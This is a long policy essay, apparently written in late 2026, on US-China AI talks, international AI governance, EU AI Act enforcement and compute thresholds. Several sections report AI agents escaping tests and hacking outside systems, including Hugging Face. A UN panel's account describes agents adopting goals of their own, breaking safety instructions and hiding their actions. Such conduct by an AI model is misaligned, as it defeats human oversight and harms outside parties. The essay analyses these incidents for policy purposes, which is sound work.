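Optimists about the talks argue that neither country benefits if an AI system escapes human control, so the two can cooperate on that danger while competing on everything else. Before the September meeting, the Center for American Progress (2026) urged officials to discuss the danger seriously, citing recent incidents with rogue AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent wants the dialogue to cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before release. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua makes a similar case from the Chinese side in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), and calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks.

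The American and Chinese governments have probably never feared losing control of AI at the same time. In Geneva, the Americans worried about runaway AI, while the Chinese reportedly showed little concern. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Xi was stressing human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. The Chinese Communist Party, which wants to control what chatbots tell its citizens, may also mean something different by "human control" than American officials do.

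Fear can also lead a government to race to develop AI if its officials think the other side will be more careless. But a channel for communicating about incidents requires only that both countries want to avoid starting a war by mistake, which they plainly do. Limits on AI development would require the deeper agreement that the optimists assume.

### Are talks a way to slow the leader?

People in both countries suspect that the other side wants to talk because it is losing. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington asked for the September discussions because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, as Asia Times (2026) reported. American sceptics worry that China would use talks to restrict American labs, or to get better chips in return for vague promises.

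These suspicions don't fit what the governments have agreed to, since an emergency channel doesn't slow either country's AI development. Greer kept chip controls off the agenda in September, according to Wang, and the Commerce Department tightened them days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent told CNBC that American labs had to keep their lead.

If the talks turned to limits on AI training, worry about the terms would be reasonable, because the design of a limit determines which country it restricts more. Suppose that the largest American lab can carry out a training run of 10^27 operations and the largest Chinese lab a run of 10^26. A shared ceiling of 10^26 would restrict only the American lab and let its rival catch up. A freeze on all new frontier models would stop both labs but preserve the American lead. Beijing would prefer the ceiling and Washington the freeze. Negotiators might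 find a compromise, such as equal waiting periods after each new model, but any of these limits would need verification that doesn't exist yet.

### Would only a binding halt be enough?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, argue that hotlines and waiting periods don't address the main danger, which is that an artificial superintelligence could kill everyone no matter which country built it, because nobody knows how to control one. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop development until it could proceed safely.

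The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and puts runs above 10^22 under supervision. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a registered, monitored facility. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so an unregistered group couldn't realistically reach that limit. The draft also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify, because better methods could make the limits on computing power useless.

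Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this doesn't exist. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, so the rule would apply to university laboratories and small companies, and the ban on research would restrict what scientists may study and publish. Countries outside the coalition could keep developing AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, has accepted that governments might have to bomb a rogue data centre, which could start the kind of war the treaty is partly meant to prevent.

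Supporters reply that these drawbacks are small next to human extinction, and that governments have an unusually good point of control because only a few companies can make advanced chips. That reply is sound if they are right about the danger. Someone who thinks the danger is real but much smaller could reasonably prefer limits that are easier to reverse. Both approaches first require an accurate count of chips and a tested way to inspect training runs, and the two governments could start on those without agreeing on a halt.

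American law is another obstacle. Xi can order Chinese labs to stop training a model with few legal constraints, but no statute clearly gives an American president that power over companies. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and Congress would probably have to pass a separate law to bind the labs and admit foreign inspectors to their data centres. Until it does, a president who promised Xi a halt would have to rely on the companies to comply voluntarily.

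## How American choices affect rules and institutions abroad

Only China has labs that come close to the American ones, but nearly every country will use the AI systems these labs build. Many governments have tried to agree on rules for those systems. Since 2023 the United States has led some of these efforts, stayed out of others, and pressed foreign governments to soften a few.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

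Britain held the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with strong American support. Vice President Kamala Harris attended, and both governments announced AI safety institutes around the same time. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration was not binding, but the summit commissioned an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and at the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies.

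At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American companies. Britain, by contrast, objected that the statement was vague about global governance and did too little to address national security. The American refusal made the statement somewhat less prestigious but had little practical effect, since the statement imposed no duties.

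A year later the same administration signed a declaration in New Delhi, at the first of these summits held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Daily Sabah reported that 86 countries, including China, had signed, and that the declaration contained no concrete commitments (2026, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*). More countries signed later, and the signatories include every member of the G7 (Global Government Forum, 2026, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*). The declaration stresses respect for national sovereignty (Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*), and this made it easy for Washington to accept. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said in Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

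| Summit | Who signed | United States | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Safety institutes; an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Company safety policies; plans for a network of institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Refused | Broad principles; a foundation for public-interest AI |
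| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries at first, more later | Signed | Voluntary projects, such as pooling research capacity |

The longer lists of signatures came with weaker texts, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of a summit's success. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a shift of focus in New Delhi from AI's hazards to spreading its benefits, which many poorer countries had wanted from the start. Bengio's report continued after this shift, but the United States, which had backed the first edition in January 2025, didn't back the second in February 2026.

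### The institute network drops "safety" from its name

In November 2024 the United States hosted the San Francisco launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government AI testers. Its mission statement (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, such as checking whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English.

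Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit, and the American centre dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also dropped the word that December, after a meeting in San Diego, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network.

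The United States remained a member of the network of AI safety institutes when it narrowed its focus to scientific measurement, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The network has since met in Seoul and published guidance on testing, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The narrower, more technical purpose probably made it easier for American testers to stay, and without them the network would have lost members who work with most of the leading labs. But the members have agreed only on how to measure dangerous abilities, and each government still decides for itself what level is unacceptable.

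### What the EU requires of American labs

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Every developer must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

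These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information and access to a model, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales. For a lab with $40 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times California's maximum for a single violation.

A voluntary code of practice gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Both must still obey the Act and show in other ways that they do.

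### American pressure on Brussels

The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code (Bertuzzi 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Most American pressure since then has been about other laws. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from the United States over Europe's rules for social media. In June 2026, a day after the EU ratified a trade deal, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax, but Brussels refused to change its position (Stan 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*).

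The following month, members of Congress asked Trump to investigate two EU laws under Section 301, which lets the president impose tariffs in response to unfair trade practices (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). One of them, the Digital Markets Act, restricts how the largest online platforms treat smaller rivals. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reports that Trump agreed to an investigation and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. In October the administration repeated that it wouldn't lower tariffs on European steel unless the EU enforced the Digital Markets Act less strictly, according to a POLITICO story quoted by Penfrat (2026).

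In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. American officials welcomed looser rules, but so did many European companies, which had asked for a pause because the technical standards weren't ready. If Washington wanted to protect frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the delay achieved very little, because it left the duties that matter most to them in force. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay didn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

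### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the models that had broken into outside systems during tests that summer. One of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The office's questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

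Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, as cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal question, raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It doesn't exempt "testing in real world conditions", so the Commission could argue that a test stopped being exempt once an agent reached Hugging Face's servers. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and hacking Hugging Face was not the agent's intended purpose.

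A more promising approach, which Bloomberg's sources described, is to treat the escapes as evidence that the labs failed to assess risks properly. The Commission's case would be stronger if it could show that a model already on sale in Europe had the same weakness. Otherwise the exemption would leave a serious gap in the law, because the world's most capable model is usually one that a lab hasn't released yet.

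Staffing is another weakness of the European Commission's AI Office. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40, and Lawfare cites a recommendation of at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can appoint outside experts to test models, but it still needs staff who can judge their findings.

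### The United Nations panel

The United States led the UN's first resolution on AI, in March 2024. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, limiting both to non-military uses. The next month Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

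In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Two of the panel's 40 members are nonetheless American, because members don't represent their governments.

The UN scientific panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel said policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. The dialogue lets governments compare policies but can't adopt binding rules.

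The next publication from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was about an American company. Released on 21 September, it summarises a study of the Hugging Face hack. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel found that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

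The findings deserve attention, though the panel can't inspect a lab or demand its records. Ahmed (2026) also reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. Such ties are a reason to publish members' interests in full, but they don't explain why the panel would be harsh about OpenAI. The White House accord came eight days after the study was published, but no public evidence connects the two.

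### Military AI

The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI in February 2023, at a summit in The Hague. Countries that endorse it promise to test military AI, review its legality, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By the end of 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The United States was asking other countries to adopt rules similar to those already in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. American officials removed a passage on human control of nuclear weapons before they opened the declaration for endorsement in November 2023.

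The summits in this series lost support when Washington withdrew. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action in The Hague. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed plan, although China didn't. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of 20 principles. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea signed, but the United States and China didn't. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate, so the American refusal probably kept other countries away too.

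In November 2023 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with the United States in favour. Two years later a similar resolution passed by 156 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voting against it. The American switch led very few other countries to withdraw their support.

However, these resolutions mainly call for more discussion. The UN group that negotiates on the weapons works by consensus, so the United States or Russia alone can block a treaty there. Other governments could negotiate a treaty outside that group, as they did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 countries joined that treaty without the United States, Russia or China, and it made the mines much less acceptable. But several of Russia's neighbours decided in 2025 to leave it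 because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same problem if its members expected to fight a country that hadn't joined.

### Exporting American AI

The administration would rather spread American products than international rules. An executive order of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting "full-stack" AI packages. Groups of companies propose a package that combines chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and name the countries they want to sell it to. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help.

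If Kenya's health ministry bought such a package for its hospitals, it would get a working system much sooner than it could build one, and an American government loan might help pay for it. But the ministry would depend on export licences for some of its chips, regular updates from an American lab and a cloud company that has to obey American sanctions. Moving to another supplier would mean testing a new model and retraining staff.

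Many richer countries already depend on American suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market, according to the research firm Synergy. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, European customers lost the model along with everyone else, and their governments had no say. Anthropic had also offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, Agence Europe reports, but when Washington lifted its restrictions, it limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. The agency therefore can't count on having the best tool for finding flaws in the networks it defends.

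Customers may leave if they think Washington will use this power against them. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. Even so, the court decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

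### Does American refusal stop international rules?

American refusal rarely stops other governments from agreeing on a text. The Paris statement, the UN panel and the Spanish principles all went ahead, and the EU is enforcing its law despite American tariffs. Of these, only the EU's law imposes legal obligations on frontier labs. The others are voluntary or advisory, and they might have had little effect on American companies even if the United States had supported them.

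American participation can also weaken rules. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature. During the negotiations the United States pushed to let countries choose how far the treaty's obligations would apply to private companies, and the final text gives countries wide discretion over this. The Biden administration then signed the treaty, but it doesn't bind the United States without ratification. If the United States had not taken part in the negotiations, the treaty might have been stronger but had fewer members.

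The United States can most effectively block international rules that require its consent or its information. It can prevent consensus on a weapons treaty, and foreign governments cannot check what an American lab does internally unless the lab cooperates or wants to keep selling in their markets. By refusing to take part, the United States can therefore usually prevent binding international limits on frontier AI development, but it cannot stop other countries from agreeing on standards, producing scientific assessments or regulating products sold in their markets.

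### Do European rules govern American labs anyway?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for global companies' tendency to follow EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more than complying. The effect works well for documents and procedures. A lab that assesses a model's risks for the AI Office has in effect assessed the same model for use in Texas. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The code of practice asks companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a third of the time California normally allows.

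But a lab can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, citing uncertainty about EU rules. A company that withheld its best model could still develop it in California. The AI Act also exempts military uses, so it couldn't have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. European rules mainly govern how American labs document, assess and report on models they sell in Europe. Whether the rules also govern what happens inside a lab depends largely on how the Commission handles the two cases it is preparing.

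### Choices for middle powers

Countries such as India, Britain, Canada, Japan and Brazil can't match American spending on AI. At the Paris summit the EU announced €20 billion for large AI computing centres. Even if the EU spent it all in one year, that would be less than 4% of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026.

India has tried to make itself useful to both sides. *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* describes the country's summit as an attempt to highlight alternatives to the race between the United States and China. During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals. Membership gives India access to American technology but could make it harder to resist an American demand later.

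A government that fears being cut off from American AI can run an open-weight model on its own computers. The best one is Chinese and is good enough for most public services. The government would still need chips and would have to check the model for security flaws and political censorship.

Middle powers would have more influence as a group. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply machines, memory and chips that American companies can't easily replace. Threatening to withhold these supplies would damage their own industries and their relations with the United States, which helps defend them, so they are more likely to use their position as suppliers to ask for reliable access to American models. Several governments could also adopt the EU's reporting rules, which would make it more expensive for a lab to ignore those rules.

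Britain has gained influence through expertise. Its AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Fable 5 before the launch, although no law required Anthropic to share the model. The testing gave British officials information that most governments didn't have. Other countries could train specialists and offer labs useful testing in return for early access, but this arrangement depends on each lab's goodwill and perhaps on the US government's permission.

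## What could strengthen or weaken American influence by 2036

Washington could force Fable 5 offline within hours because Anthropic is an American company, and it can keep Huawei out of TSMC's factories because those factories use American tools. Neither condition is certain to hold for another ten years. The laws behind these powers could also change, and some of them rely on training compute as a measure of what a model can do, a measure that is becoming less accurate.

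### Chips, Taiwan and electricity

For now the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the country hosted about 75% of the computing performance of known AI clusters, and China about 15%. The data covered only 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese companies have good reasons to hide their clusters, so China's real share may be higher.

American companies get most of their advanced chips from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024 and expects to have about 30% of its most advanced capacity there once it finishes its planned factories. A blockade of Taiwan before then would cut American companies off from most of their new chips, while Chinese factories could keep making older designs. The chips already in American data centres would keep running, so the American lead would shrink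 over several years.

Electricity is a more immediate limit. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. New power plants and grid connections take years, and people who live near data centres object to higher bills. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can more easily power inefficient chips. American companies could build data centres in the Gulf instead, but the host government would then have some influence over them.

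Forecasts of Chinese chip production depend mostly on chipmaking equipment. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports export controls, estimated that Huawei would produce 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and only 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was improving faster. To catch up by 2036, Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's would have to rise 25-fold from its 2026 level, or about 38% a year. That looks unlikely without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of one, but that it had not yet made a working chip and people close to the project considered 2030 a realistic date for that.

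China also gets chips it isn't supposed to have. Bloomberg found Nvidia's Blackwell chips in at least two Chinese data centres linked to Megaspeed, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Nvidia has stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia because of November's rule on remote access. If the halt lasts, those countries will want another supplier, though Huawei probably won't have many chips to spare for several years.

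### How a compute threshold ages

Controls on compute also weaken as developers learn to do more with less. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b rises as training methods improve. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one set of methods at several sizes, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

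At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 5 × 10^23 (10^26 ÷ 6^3) in three years. The table also gives the training cost on rented H100 chips, assuming $2 an hour per chip and 40% of their top speed. On the same assumptions, the training would cost about $140 million today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations after one year | Operations after three years | Cost after three years |
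|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5.2 million |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $650,000 |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^23 | $190,000 |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the threefold rate, an older estimate, to argue that inspectors will have to monitor more and more computing power. Ho and colleagues got the ninefold rate by looking only at the most efficient models. They acknowledge that the rate is uncertain. One Llama family gives a fourfold yearly fall, another gives a twentyfold fall, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

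They also assumed that efficiency improves equally for small and large training runs, which may be wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with a made-up example in which one technique might save 10% at 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A small developer would then gain less than the table implies. The calculation is also unreliable if extended to 2036, because if efficiency rose sixfold each year for ten years, a single H100 could train a model as good as today's best in little over an hour, which is very hard to believe.

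Even three years is enough to cause problems for the 10^26 training compute threshold in California's SB 53, and they have already started. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The law doesn't require Anthropic to publish risk summaries for those models, although the company may do so anyway. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a forum discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Mythos and Fable could still be above the threshold, since the disclosure doesn't cover every model.

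Anthropic now wants the training-compute threshold lowered to 10^25 FLOPs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks the change would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because Anthropic trains more efficiently, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But a tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of sixfold annual efficiency gains. If legislators lowered the threshold sixfold every year, a university that rented 1,000 H100s for two weeks would cross it by the end of 2029. Exempting small organisations would avoid this, but it could also exempt models as capable as today's frontier models, which a small organisation could train by then.

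Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan considers it useful for research but inadequate as the only limit, because a lab can make a model much more capable in the second stage without changing its pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. A limit on loss alone would lead labs to focus more on the second stage, which Kaplan thinks could make models less safe.

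Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much of the research AI does itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers some of these figures to the public. They are probably better indicators of danger than compute, which is a crude measure. But an inspector can count chips without a lab's help, whereas the government would need that help to measure any of these things and would mostly have to take the results on trust.

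American labs also benefit from gains in compute efficiency, so these gains don't eliminate the American advantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that better methods let more people reach an old capability, while the developers with the most compute still tend to reach new ones first. Chip controls can therefore delay a Chinese lab's access to a dangerous capability, but they can't prevent it for ten years.

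### Can rules keep up?

AI is also changing faster than its regulators. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can do doubles about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, and a model counts as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. The best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours by this measure. Most of the tasks involve software, so the trend is weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

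| Process | Time taken | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the voluntary testing framework, June to August 2026 | 2 months | 1.5 times |
| New York's RAISE Act, from passage to taking effect | 18.5 months | 35 times |
| A federal rule that takes two years | 24 months | 100 times |
| Average for 16 federal rules that the Government Accountability Office studied in 2009 | About 4 years | 10,000 times |

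A task 10,000 times as long as 27 hours would take about 135 working years. The trend may well break long before tasks reach that length, but it could make a detailed rule obsolete in less than four years. Anyone drafting a rule in December 2026 about what models can do should assume that models will be able to do considerably more by the time it takes effect.

AI progress may be accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for most of the increase. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that explanation because OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when its models learned to reason at length but agents were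 too weak to help much with research. Anthropic may have had the same one-off improvement a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes the acceleration it found on three of four measures to reasoning models. A one-off improvement would still leave regulators facing faster progress, but the pace would not keep increasing.

The government can act quickly through tools such as export control orders, but the president alone controls most of them. Congress could combine speed with permanence by writing the aim of a rule into law and letting an agency update the details. The law would have to grant that power explicitly, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. California has chosen a cautious version of this approach. From 2027, a state department will recommend new definitions each year,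 but the legislature has to adopt them.

### Elections, money and staff

Americans will elect presidents in 2028 and 2032. Trump can't run again, so on 20 January 2029 a new president could revoke his testing order and drop the term "super intelligence", as Trump revoked Biden's AI order. A rule that an agency finishes late in a presidency is only a little safer, because a new Congress can cancel it by simple majority, with the new president's signature, and bar the agency from issuing a similar one.

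Export controls will probably last longer. They rest on a 2018 statute with no expiry date, and both parties have used it against China. A president can still allow sales to China, as Trump did with Nvidia's H200 chip, so the power to restrict exports is more durable than any particular policy. The federal testing centre has also survived a change of president.

Americans want more AI regulation than current laws provide. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Pew found the same year that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited. But people who support AI safety rules can still base their votes on other issues, such as rent or health care. Concern about jobs and electricity bills, which helped shape the 2026 midterms, gives politicians a stronger reason to act, though not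 necessarily on frontier models.

Companies and investors can concentrate their money on a few races. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. The closest precedent is the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections and got a law it wanted in July 2025. Other legislators will have noticed, though this doesn't prove that the spending produced the law. A repeat is less likely with AI because the industry is split, so candidates who support safety rules can now find rich donors too.

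Whatever Congress passes, the government will need people who understand AI models. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and a good researcher can earn several times that at a frontier lab. Congress already lets the SEC and the bank regulators pay more than other agencies, and it could do the same for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Better pay might keep a director in the job for more than a few months, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest for an official who hopes to return to a lab or still owns shares in one.

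Officials also need information that companies would rather keep private. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for its October assessment, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. That seems sensible if Congress has staff who can understand the answers and keep them secret.

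### What forecasters expected of the government

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. They meant it as a prediction, not advice. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and reaches superintelligence within about a year. In one ending, the race with China continues and the AI kills everyone. In the other, according to the summary, the US government centralises computing power, merges the leading projects and brings in outside researchers. Humanity survives, but a small group of company leaders and officials controls the superintelligence.

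Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on a software engineering test by the middle of the year, but the best model scored 74.5%. They slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue. Politics has diverged more from the scenario. No company has the lead that OpenBrain had in it, and the government has tested and restricted models without merging any projects.

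The same forecasters have changed their dates several times since. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a lab's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a small change. After METR's assessment of Anthropic came out, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4% under even the forecasters' most aggressive model. The forecasters now expect AI that can replace a lab's human researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

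These revisions are a reason to take the forecast's direction more seriously than its date. The group deserves credit for publishing its mistakes, but it revised its forecast this much after one report, with most of the evidence redacted, and could reverse the change after the next.

*AI 2040*, the other scenario by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), recommends a much larger role for governments. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the AI Futures Project's full scenario, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

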